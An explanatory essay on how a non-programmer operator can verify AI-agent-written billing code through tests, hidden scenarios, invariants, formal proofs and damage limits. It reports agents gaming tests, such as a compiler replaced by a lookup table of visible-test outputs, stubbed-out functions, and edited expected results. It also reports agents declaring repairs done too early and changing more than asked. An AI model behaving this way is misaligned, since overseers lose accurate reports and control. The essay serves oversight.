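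Newer evidence is more favorable to agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests with and without signs of an agent in 391 Java projects, up to April 2026. In agent-supported pull requests, 6.4% of new tests had no checks, compared with 10.6% of new tests from people. Some of the difference may arise because people more often put checks in separate helper functions, where the researchers did not count them. In most other respects, the two groups' tests had a similar structure.

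The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Milanese and colleagues counted any check, however weak, while Banik and colleagues required a comparison with a specific value or a similarly strict check. Neither study could establish whether the expected value was right, so a test that expects a refund of $3.33 would count as strong in both, even if that amount were wrong.

Agents' tests may also miss the new code altogether. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines agents changed in Java and only 27.0% in Python. Milanese and colleagues report that the tests agents added in that study raised that share in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests that changed both code and tests, and in 22.5% of the Python ones.

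The billing operator can ask for a coverage report, which lists the parts of the code that no test runs. If the refund files are on the list, she knows to worry without having to read the code. Software can also flag new tests that contain no checks. Neither measure can show that the existing tests expect the right amounts.

### Tests from requirements, before the code

In test-driven development, a programmer first writes a failing test, then just enough code to make it pass. An agent can do the same, and there is now fairly good evidence that it should.

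Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty solutions that five AI models had written for short programming tasks, leaving out faults that were easy to find. The models' tests detected about 25% of the faults when the models wrote them from the task description alone, and about 14% when they wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code.

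Giving a model both the description and the code was hardly better than giving it the code alone. Asking it to reason step by step, to summarize the code first or to check its own tests afterward didn't close the gap either. The researchers had the models fix only tests that wouldn't run, and never asked them to revise a test because it failed, so the acceptance rule can't explain this result. This suggests that merely seeing faulty code makes a model's tests worse.

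Writing tests from descriptions did not produce more tests or run more of the code. These tests often triggered fewer faults, meaning that there were fewer cases where the faulty program gave a different result from the correct one. But when they did trigger a fault, they were more likely to expect the correct result. This advantage lasted even with vaguer descriptions, which is encouraging for an operator whose policies are not perfectly written.

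However, three quarters of the faults still went undetected. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) tried a similar remedy on existing tests. They took tests that triggered a fault and had a model write new expected results from the task description, without seeing the code. In test suites chosen by mutation score (a measure explained below), the share of faults detected rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. Suites chosen by coverage didn't improve at all. The researchers attribute this to the unchanged inputs, but the suites that improved also had unchanged inputs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

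Both studies used short programming exercises. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) came closer to an operator's situation in a pilot with ten real bugs from a Java library. The researchers described the correct behavior in plain business language, and five models wrote code to produce the expected results without seeing the program. Depending on the model, the answers agreed with the researchers' own reading of the requirement in an average of 66% to 89% of test cases. All five models handled a calendar rule perfectly, but none did well on a rule that required counting digits in several steps. Ma and Eisty wrote the requirements after seeing how developers had fixed each bug, so the requirements described exactly the behavior that mattered, whereas an operator writing a refund policy doesn't know in advance where the bug will be.

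The billing operator can use this method without programming. She gives one agent her billing policies but no access to the code, and asks it to list situations and the expected charge for each. A second agent turns the list into tests, and a third writes the feature. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. One agent turns a specification into tests and another works until the tests pass, so people spend their effort on the specification. The paper also cites a review by Fawzy and colleagues in which 10% of practitioners handed quality checks back to the AI that had written the code.

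She can also insist on seeing each new test fail once. A test for a new feature or a bug fix should fail on the old code and pass on the new. If it passes on both, it doesn't test the change. She can tell this from the two results alone, though a test can also fail for the wrong reason, such as a misspelled name.

Working test-first doesn't protect features that already exist. In *TDAD* (2026), a coding agent given 100 repair tasks caused 562 failures in tests that had passed before, an average of 6.5 per patch it produced. *TDAD* concludes that agents benefit more from knowing which existing tests to check than from instructions on how to work test-first. An operator can get much of this benefit by having software run every test before each merge.

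### Mutation scores

Mutation can also measure a whole set of tests. A tool makes many small errors in the code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered version. The mutation score is the share of these errors that make at least one test fail, excluding changes that don't affect what the program does.

A low score reveals weak tests. Suppose the only refund test is for a member who cancels immediately, so the unused share of the month is 1. If the tool replaces a multiplication by that share with a division, the refund is still $30, because multiplying and dividing by 1 give the same result. The test passes, so the tool reports that no test caught the error. Even in established projects, tests miss many such errors. In the changed code that Charoosaei and colleagues studied, existing tests caught 59% of mutations in SciPy and 54% in Qiskit, but only 16% in the part of pandas they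 examined.

But a high mutation score can be misleading, because it measures how well tests detect changes to the present code, whether or not that code is right. For example, the fault-enforcing test expects a refund of $3.33 after 20 days. If the tool changes the second proration from a multiplication to a division, the refund becomes $30, the test fails, and the tool counts the error as caught. The test would also fail if someone corrected the code to pay $10.

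Hamidi and colleagues found that selecting tests by mutation score or coverage does little to help detect faults that AI models make. They collected 6,066 fairly hard faults and a large pool of AI-written tests, then repeatedly drew sets of tests that matched the whole pool's mutation score or its coverage. Sets chosen by mutation score triggered an average of 32% of the faults, and those chosen by two kinds of coverage triggered 33% and 39%. All three kinds of set detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults. The tests often made the faulty code misbehave, but then checked for the wrong result.

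A mutation score is still a useful warning for the billing operator. She can have an agent run the tool on the refund code and add tests until the score rises, which would at least replace tests that check almost nothing. But the expected results should come from her policies. Otherwise the agent can raise the score by adding tests that only confirm what the code already does.

### Scenarios hidden from the coding agent

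An agent that can read the tests may write code that passes them without doing everything the specification requires. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system's core. The agents could see and run tests of individual features. The specification also required the program to handle combinations of those features, but the researchers withheld the tests for these.

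Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but often far fewer of the hidden ones. For Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between the two pass rates was about 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gaps grew with program size. Zhao and colleagues found a maximum gap of 21 points among tasks with under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. Size explained only part of the variation, and the largest task had about 110,000 lines, so the trend can't be used to estimate the gap for a 300,000-line billing service.

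*SpecBench* calls the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. Most of it looked more like ordinary bad design. In one database task, for instance, an agent wrote separate code for joining tables and for grouping records, and each piece passed its own tests, but the two couldn't work together. A billing service could easily have the same weakness if it handled pauses, plan changes and cancellations correctly on their own but failed when a member did all three in a month.

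Showing agents more combined tests helped on some tasks but not others. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it grew by 25 points on a task involving a compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run. Tests can also leave out a whole category of situations. Zhao and colleagues examined a 186,000-line compiler that Claude had built under human supervision and that had passed a well-known suite of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. In nearly all the failures, it accepted a faulty program that it should have rejected, because the original suite contained only valid programs. For the billing operator, the equivalent would be a request that the service should refuse, such as a second refund for the same month.

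These results show that hidden scenarios find problems that visible tests miss. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether a business that uses hidden scenarios ends up with better software, though a business is unlikely to fix problems it hasn't found.

The operator can write such scenarios in plain language. The ten predictions she might make to test her own understanding would be a good start, especially if they combine several events. She would need to store them where the coding agents can't read them, and have a separate agent run them on a copy of the service. If one fails, she should tell the coding agent which policy the service broke, but not the exact figures. Each repair still reveals something about the scenario, so she will need to write new ones from time to time.

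### Agents that game the tests

Sometimes an agent makes a test pass without doing the work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. The agent may tamper with the standard of correctness, for example by editing an expected result or skipping a test, or it may write code that works only for the inputs in the visible tests.

The most striking case in *SpecBench* takes the second form. Codex, asked to build a compiler, used an existing compiler to get the correct outputs for the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run selected the table because it used only the visible score. Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits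 were rare.

How rare exploits are depends on the situation. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman in which training models by trial and error raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. In Vaid's experiments, where honest code could not pass, the rate among agents working alone was 7%.

In ordinary projects, Milanese and colleagues could measure only the crudest kind of tampering, where an existing test loses its last remaining check. This happened to 0.79% of the tests that agent-supported pull requests modified and 0.49% of those that people modified. Most cases came from a few projects, and some may have been harmless reorganization, so the researchers don't conclude that agents weaken tests more often than people do. They also looked only at merged pull requests, and the ones reviewers rejected may have contained worse tampering.

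An operator can use ordinary permissions to prevent much of the tampering. Agents may add tests freely, but software blocks any change to an approved test until she agrees to it. She might not get many such requests, since Milanese and colleagues found that agent-supported pull requests modify and delete existing tests less often than human ones in the same project. An agent can still write code that fits only the locked tests, which is another reason to keep some scenarios hidden.

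### Expected results from the operator

The operator knows what a gym member should get back, so she can supply the expected results herself. None of these studies asked a person who can't program to do this, and nobody seems to have measured how much it would help. Hamidi's figures suggest that putting the right expected result in every test would have raised the share of faults detected from 1–2% to at most 32–39%. The tests would still have missed the other faults because none of their inputs triggered them.

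An agent could draft a table of situations, with the plan, the dates and what the member did, and leave the amount blank for her to fill in. If it had already written $3.33 next to a correct sentence about refunding unused days, she might approve the figure without calculating it herself. Ma and Eisty cite research in which business professionals often overlooked flaws in AI-written analyses, even when finding them required no programming knowledge.

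At two minutes each, 90 situations would take her three hours, and she would have to revisit them only when a policy changed. They wouldn't cover everything. If the double proration affects only members who have paused their subscriptions, her $10 example will miss it unless the member in the test has done so too. She can't be expected to know that, but an agent that has read the code can suggest situations that use different parts of it. Reading the code does less harm here, because the agent chooses only the inputs.

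She won't be able to fill in some of the blanks at first. For example, a member might pause after ten days and then cancel during the pause. Her policy may not cover whether he gets a refund for the 20 days he paid for and never used, although the code already pays him some amount.

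## When can a system be trusted without being understood?

If the operator filled in the expected amounts for ninety test cases and the billing service passed, she would know that it handles those ninety cases correctly. But her customers can produce thousands of other combinations of pauses, plan changes and cancellations. To trust the service with all of them without reading the code, she would need a rule that covers every case and a way to check that the code follows it.

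Not knowing how a system works inside is harmless only if the requirement it must meet is short enough for a person to judge whether it is the right one, and if something independent of the builder checks that the system meets it. The clearest example comes from mathematics.

### A proof that nobody read

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that no paper explained the argument. Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 28 years of full-time work to read the code. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day.

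The statements the code proves take up twenty-odd lines, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, and the main one is older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how a formal statement of the hypothesis was written for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Experts in Lean and number theory have vetted the statement, and neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit their argument.

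The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks: that the statement is right, that the code compiles without errors, that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and that every step is valid. To check that the theorem matched the statement, the community put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and compared it with Alpöge's theorem using two independent tools. To check the steps, several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, went through a raw export of the proof, so that malicious code in the source could not interfere. One of them finished in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

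The community used several proof checkers because any one of them could have a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts how people using AI models found a spate of such bugs in 2026 and began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. He has never seen an agent do this unless asked to. Independently written programs can still share faults, as the N-version experiments showed, so Breitner built a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

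Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model had found the proof. That connection matters much less here than it would in a code review, where the result depends on the model's judgment. A proof checker is ordinary software that gives the same answer whoever runs it, and dozens of other people reported that the code compiled for them too.

The statement is the weak point. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example in which two lines of code seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The statement compiles, but in Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so it is false. Nobody could prove it, and the failure would eventually reveal the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one gives no such warning. OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers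 with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI never claimed that it did.)

Some statements are also too long to judge at a glance, and even a perfect checker doesn't help if nobody can tell whether it checked the right statement. Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

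### Comparison with a trusted reference

Ordinary software rarely has a twenty-line statement of what it should do, but sometimes an older program already does the same job. The new program then only has to behave like the old one.

Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust prevents most such mistakes automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days under Sumner's supervision. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the story, but he is unusually specific about what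 went wrong.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, then tried the rules on three files. After that, up to 64 agents worked through all 1,448 files. Two other agents reviewed each piece of work. They saw only the changes and were told to assume the changes were wrong. When the agents had to get the code to compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed their instructions and had them redo the work instead of repairing it by hand. At Anthropic's standard prices, the project would have cost around $165,000.

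Bun's existing tests served as the reference. They were written in TypeScript and ran the finished program from outside, so they worked whatever language the program was in. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Some tests checked for memory leaks, while others opened as many network connections as the machine allowed or changed a website's code 100 times to check that the page updated each time. The tests were older than the Rust code, so the agents could not have copied their own misunderstandings into them. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he confirmed that they were really running before he merged the port.

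By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the old version didn't have, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the feature worked for developers but sometimes failed for users. In another case, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed an old counting error that the agents had faithfully copied from the Zig code.

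The team then went beyond the reference by using software to feed altered and unusual input to every part of Bun that reads files. These 100 billion runs led to about 15 repairs. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June. The public release came on 20 August, after Sumner had missed several announced dates. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen complains about the delays and more than 5,000 open pull requests. These are fair worries about how the project is run, but weak evidence about the port itself, since the same release included fixes for over 2,900 issues.

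Sumner knew the original well and read much of the new code side by side with it, so he didn't rely on comparison alone. The type checker described in Sumner (2026), *Bun v1.4.3*, might be a purer case of relying on comparison. It is also a port, and it passes all of the conformance tests for TypeScript. Bun also runs the tests of Node.js, the older program it aims to replace, and several of its main parts pass 97% of them, according to Bun (2026). Other people wrote both sets of tests for their own products, so Bun's agents had no influence on what counts as correct.

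When a gym moves to the billing operator from another company, she could run both services on the same members for a month, with hers charging nobody, and compare every amount. She would need to explain each difference, and the old company might have made the mistake. The comparison wouldn't cover features the old company never offered. She can't compare against an earlier version of her own service instead, because it may already contain the double proration.

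### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that must hold at all times, whatever the code does. The operator can state one without knowing the right answer in any particular case. For cancellations, a good one is

refund + charge for days used = amount paid.

The member who paid $30 and canceled after 20 days used $20 worth of membership. The faulty code refunds $3.33, which brings the total to $23.33 instead of $30. The missing $6.67 shows that something is wrong before anyone works out the correct refund.

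For a price *P* and an unused share *u*, the code refunds *P* × *u*², while the charge for the days used is *P* × (1 − *u*). The amount missing from the sum is

*P* − *P* × *u*² − *P* × (1 − *u*) = *P* × *u* × (1 − *u*).

This is zero only if the member cancels immediately or has used the whole month, so the invariant exposes the fault on every day in between. The operator's older rule, that a refund never exceeds the payment, never exposes it, because *u*² is never more than 1. Both rules are true and sound sensible, but she can find out which is useful by testing them on a result she knows is wrong, such as the $3.33.

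The refund and the charge for days used must come from separate calculations. If the check finds the charge by subtracting the refund from the payment, it gets $26.67, and the two amounts add up to $30 even if the refund is wrong. An agent could easily take that shortcut without meaning to deceive. The operator should require the check to multiply the days used by the daily price.

Software can generate thousands of random plans, dates and cancellations and test the invariant on each, without her supplying expected results. But the invariant doesn't determine which policy is right. Suppose a member pauses after ten days and cancels during the pause. If paused days count as used, he owes $30 and gets nothing back. If they don't, he owes $10 and gets $20 back. Both results add up to $30, so both pass the test. Exceptions also make the invariant longer. If the gym keeps a $5 cancellation fee,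 the sum needs another term, and rounding to whole cents requires a small tolerance.

### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every case, including rare ones that random trials can miss. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Programmers can apply the same idea to code by writing a contract, in which a precondition specifies the allowed inputs and a postcondition specifies what must be true of the result. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every allowed input.

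For a refund, the precondition might be that the days used lie between zero and the length of the month. Leaving rounding aside, the postcondition would be

refund × days in the month = price × days unused.

A refund of $10 satisfies the postcondition, since 10 × 30 = 30 × 10, but a refund of $3.33 doesn't, so the verifier would reject code that prorates twice. If the postcondition required only that the refund not exceed the price, the verifier would accept the faulty code, and the service would refund $3.33 instead of $10.

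In the first half of 2026, AI models were still weak at writing code together with a specification and a proof that the code meets it. *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. The strongest wrote working code for 97.51% of them and a correct specification for 57.16%, but proofs for only 13.82%. It produced all three together for 6.76%. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reached 7.79% on a large subset of the problems with a team of seven agents running on Claude Opus 4.7. The best earlier figure on that subset was 5.51%, but the comparison is only approximate because the numbers of attempts and repairs differed.

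These results probably understate what models can do at the end of the year. Anthropic's 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem and Alpöge's 17 million suggest that leading models can write very long proofs when someone pays for enough attempts. Proving that a refund function meets a one-line contract should be far easier than either.

Specifications may not improve as quickly as proofs, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid but not whether a specification expresses what someone wanted. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. For the billing service, that user is the operator.

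### Specifications that are too weak

Vempaty and colleagues show that code can be "verified" without being checked for correctness. They recreated an existing system for producing verified code and ran it on a common set of programming exercises. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For these, the verifier had confirmed, for example, that the code would eventually finish, but not that it gave the right answer. The system's designers had never asked for general postconditions, so the mistake is to read the 99.1% as a measure of correctness.

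Their own system requires all verified code to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another, probably because the specifications were incomplete. They give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a function that always returns 0 passes verification.

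*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 AI-written programs that a verifier had accepted together with their AI-written contracts. Only 42.3% passed all three further checks on the contract. That figure understates the contracts' quality, since many failed only because the verifier couldn't prove them equivalent to a reference contract. About 24% of the programs had firmer evidence against them, usually a specific example that the contract got wrong. One contract, for a function that picks the shortest list from a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. The models were mostly older ones, such as GPT-4o. Setups that got more programs past the verifier did not consistently produce better contracts.

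Models seem to write worse specifications when the code they are given is faulty, as they do with tests. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and two other models write specifications for incorrect programs. Only about a quarter of each model's specifications were correct. The stronger models wrote more specifications that the verification tool could read, but the specifications' fit to the requirements did not improve as much.

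### How well people catch a wrong specification

The best evidence comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which compared the specification errors people found by reviewing 300 formally specified problems with those found during proof attempts. Together, the two methods found errors in 14 problems. Reviewers caught 12 of these and proof attempts caught 5, with 3 caught by both. In the nine problems that only reviewers caught, the wrong statement had been successfully proved.

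Careful reviewers did much better than the proof attempts, but they did not find every problem. If the two methods worked independently, the expected total would be 12 × 5 ÷ 3 = 20 problems, which would leave six that neither had found. This estimate is very rough because the two methods found only three problems in common.

Other results are less encouraging. *Intent Formalization* gives an example of a specification that expert reviewers had labeled "strong" but that an automatic check showed to be incomplete. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in the notation rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. Nobody had planted errors for the students to find, so the ratings may mean that the specifications were good. Wang and colleagues also found that reference contracts can be wrong. They screened 762, reviewed 61 suspicious ones, and judged 36 of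 those to be probably defective.

AI models can help look for errors in a specification but can't establish whether it is correct. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) asked models whether a specification contained an error. They agreed with the majority of three human judges 64% of the time and raised too many false alarms.

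None of these studies tested people who, like the billing operator, can't read the notation. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a method that might help her. A model translates the formal specification back into plain language, and other models compare the translation with the original request, clause by clause. She could make that comparison herself, but she would be relying on the translation being accurate.

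She can test the contract with examples instead of reading it. Software can show her whether the contract accepts the correct refund of $10 and rejects $3.33, $0 and $30. The wrong amounts matter most, because a weak contract also accepts every right answer. Wang and colleagues weakened the postconditions of 415 contracts, and test cases with wrong outputs exposed 334 of them.

### Which parts of a one-person system qualify

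A complete specification of the billing service would have to cover discounts, pauses, failed cards, tax in every place where a subscriber lives, and combinations of these. It might run to hundreds of pages, and no one could judge it as a whole. Proving each piece separately doesn't avoid the problem, because the two pieces that together cause the double proration could each have a valid proof. The proofs would reveal the fault only if the second piece's precondition required the amount it receives to equal what the member had paid.

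Some parts do have requirements short enough to judge.

| Part of the service | Requirement | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | The entries for each payment or refund add up to zero, and a closed subscription has no balance left | A small program that adds up the entries |
| Refunds | Refund plus charge for days used equals amount paid | A separate calculation from dates and prices |
| Access rules | A gym sees only its own members | Test accounts that request every kind of record from every other gym |
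| Data formats | A file fits the published format and comes back unchanged after export and import | A checker from the format's publisher |

The operator can check the ledger against the double-entry bookkeeping rule that every amount leaving one account must enter another. The double proration would leave $6.67 in a former member's account, where the rule about closed subscriptions would expose it. If the code instead moved that money into the gym's income, the ledger would balance, and only the separate refund calculation would show the error.

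Access rules can have stronger guarantees than a set of test accounts can provide. Cedar is Amazon's language for access rules. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, proved security properties of the model, and then compared the production code with it on many inputs. Someone running a business alone could use a product like Cedar instead of having agents invent their own access system, though she would still have to write the right rules.

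No checker can decide whether the service should charge $1.30 for a short overlap between plans, whether three days is the right delay before retrying a card, or whether an invoice is clear to a gym member, because these are matters of judgment. A checker could compare the service's tax calculations against tax law, but the law needs interpretation and it changes.

The checks also protect only what passes through them. Every Lean proof goes through a small trusted core, even if the proof is millions of lines long. The operator could ask for a similar design, in which one small ledger component records all charges and refunds, rejects any that break the rules, and is the only code that can write to the ledger directly. The rest of the 300,000 lines could then be wrong in many ways without recording an unbalanced refund, but they could still charge $40 to the wrong member, because that entry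 would balance.

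## How can an operator limit the damage of a failure nobody foresaw?

The billing operator can foresee a charge to the wrong member, but she can't foresee every fault in the 300,000 lines, so she also needs protection that doesn't depend on predicting them. She can get some by controlling the service's connections to the outside. Even an unforeseen fault can take a member's money only through the payment processor, and it can leak data only through the website, email or some other outgoing connection. The operator holds the accounts for all of these, so she can set limits there without reading any code.

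### Actions that nobody can undo

Limits matter most where a mistake is permanent. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an agent's action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action must already have the power to restore that state, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. An email to every gym member fails the last condition as soon as one person reads it. *CoAgent* (2026) classes payments as impossible to reverse. The operator can refund a wrong charge, but the refund is a second payment, and the member's bank may already have charged an overdraft fee.

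She can therefore give agents accounts that read live data and propose changes but can't delete records, email all customers or move money. She also has to keep passwords for more powerful accounts out of every file the agents can read, since the agent in the PocketOS case found its access token in an unrelated file. The service needs limits too, because the code that agents write runs with the service's permissions, not the agents'. Its database account shouldn't be able to delete whole tables, and its key to the payment processor shouldn't be able to change the bank account that receives a gym's money.

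Asking the operator to approve each risky action is weaker protection. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, but someone who approves nearly all of them can easily miss one that doesn't.

Ji and colleagues also gave agents 2,208 versions of 69 routine maintenance tasks, with no human confirming each step. Nearly all left the action or its target somewhat unclear, for example by asking for the removal of "the old one". When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared or live system barely made them more cautious. Careful instructions would presumably produce fewer errors, but an operator handling an emergency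 at night may well write vague ones.

### Backups and a rehearsed restore

A backup is useful only if whatever destroys the database can't also destroy the backup. The operator can keep the backup with a different company, under a password no agent has. She also needs older copies, because a fault that slowly corrupts invoices will spread into every new backup. She can rehearse a recovery by restoring a copy onto an empty machine, timing the process, and comparing last month's totals with the payment processor's records.

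Restoring data can itself cause harm. Suppose the service charges 500 cards in the morning, and at noon the operator restores last night's backup. The restored database has no record of the morning's charges, so the service may charge the 500 cards again. She has to keep charges halted until she adds the missing payments from the payment processor's list.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem on a small scale. When they deleted a table that an agent had created, the test database looked exactly as it had before, but they also erased a row someone had since added. Restoring whole files from saved copies erased later edits in the same way. Merging the versions preserved edits to separate paragraphs, but a person still had to resolve overlapping ones.

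### Releasing changes to a few customers first

In a staged release, a small share of customers get the new version while the rest stay on the old one. If the double proration had first reached only 5% of gyms, about five members a month would have lost money instead of 100.

But a fault is also harder to notice in a small group. Those gyms would have about three refunds a day. If 5% of refunds are wrong, the chance of at least one wrong refund is about 16% in a day and about 70% in a week, and someone would still have to check the amounts to notice it.

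At 40 changes a day, a week's trial covers 280 changes. The operator could bundle them, except for urgent repairs, into one weekly release. If something went wrong, she wouldn't know which change had caused it, but she could still withdraw the whole bundle.

Software can return to the last good version automatically when, say, failed payments pass a set level. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5% of severe incidents. Going back a version could end many incidents of that kind if the bug is recent. However, the "last good version" is only the last one that set off no alarm, and the double proration sets off none. Going back also restores the code but not the data, so it doesn't repay anyone, and the old code may be unable to read records that the new version has changed. The operator can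 check whether the old code can read them by practicing the return on a copy.

### Volume limits and a manual fallback

The operator can work out from the plan prices how much the service should charge on a given day. A separate program can then halt all charges once the day's total passes 120% of that amount. If a fault charges every member a second time after the normal run, the limit stops it when about a fifth of them have paid twice. The limit has to be outside the code that agents can change, preferably at the payment processor. The limit won't catch small errors, and if she sets it too low, it will block correct charges on busy days.

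Spending limits on cloud and AI services work similarly, but they protect the operator's money. Shutting down the server would stop gyms from collecting their own money, so a spending limit should stop the coding agents first.

After a halt, the gyms still need to run their businesses. Each night the service could export a list of every member's plan, next payment date and amount due to a file the operator can open without the service. She could then make urgent refunds by hand through the processor's website and give each gym its own part of the list. Most subscription payments can wait a few days, so halting charges usually does much less harm than making wrong ones. The list contains personal data, though, so she has to encrypt it and limit who can open it.

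### Outside records and hand-checked samples

A fault that stays within these limits can continue for years. Matching the ledger to the bank statement reveals missing and duplicate payments but not the $3.33 refunds, because the bank statement doesn't show what the service owed.

The operator has to recompute a random sample of refunds by hand to find these faults. Checking sixty refunds at three minutes each takes her three hours and gives her a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching a fault that affects 5% of refunds. The same sample is much less likely to reveal a rarer fault.

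| Share of refunds that are wrong | Chance that 60 include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that every refund is equally likely to be in the sample and that she recognizes every wrong one. If she overlooks one error in five, her chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of refunds by checking 60 falls from 95% to 91%. If she overlooks none and checks 60 a month, she has a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of refunds within five months. By then, about 100 members will have received the wrong amount.

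She can improve her chances by also checking refunds to unusual groups of members. If the double proration affects only members who once paused their subscriptions, checking a few of their refunds would almost certainly reveal it. An agent that has read the code could suggest four such groups, and she might check five refunds from each, plus 40 chosen at random.

She should also draw the sample from cancellations, because a list of refunds leaves out members who were owed a refund but never got one. A gym's own list of cancellations is better still, because it includes people who canceled at the front desk but whose requests never reached the service.

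Members can check their refunds if each notice shows the calculation, such as "$30 paid, 20 of 30 days used", next to the amount. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that people affected by an agent's action should be able to identify and dispute it without access to the agent's console. The billing service could give each refund a reference number and provide an address where a person reads the replies.

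### How well agents repair live systems

When an alarm goes off, the operator will probably ask an agent to fix the problem. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this. They ran business applications with simulated traffic, introduced faults, and gave agents an hour to fix each of 20 problems. An agent passed only if the service recovered, the repair lasted, and the agent had changed nothing outside its permitted scope.

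The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of its trials. Across all reasoning settings, Astra passed an average of 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 54%. The operator may see better results on ordinary problems, because Fu and colleagues chose tasks that target the weaknesses of leading models, and newer models have come out since.

Agents usually made a correct change within minutes (median 3.3). In 55% of trials they made every change in the reference solution, yet 41% of those trials still failed. About half of these failed because the agent stopped before the service had recovered, often leaving damage from the fault unrepaired. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, for example by pushing a setting it had just corrected past its limit. More reasoning barely helped. In the billing service, an agent might correct the code behind a double charge and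 report success without reversing the duplicate charges. The operator should therefore keep comparing charges with invoices for several days after a repair.

Tian and colleagues created a much harsher test, with about sixty faults in an hour and roughly six active at once. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before they ended. A program that followed fixed rules and used no AI model got the second-best overall score. The researchers used cheaper models and a deliberately heavy load, so one can infer little from the results about a small business. They note that agents repaired up to 78.5% of the problems in *SREGym* (2026), which presents incidents one at a time.

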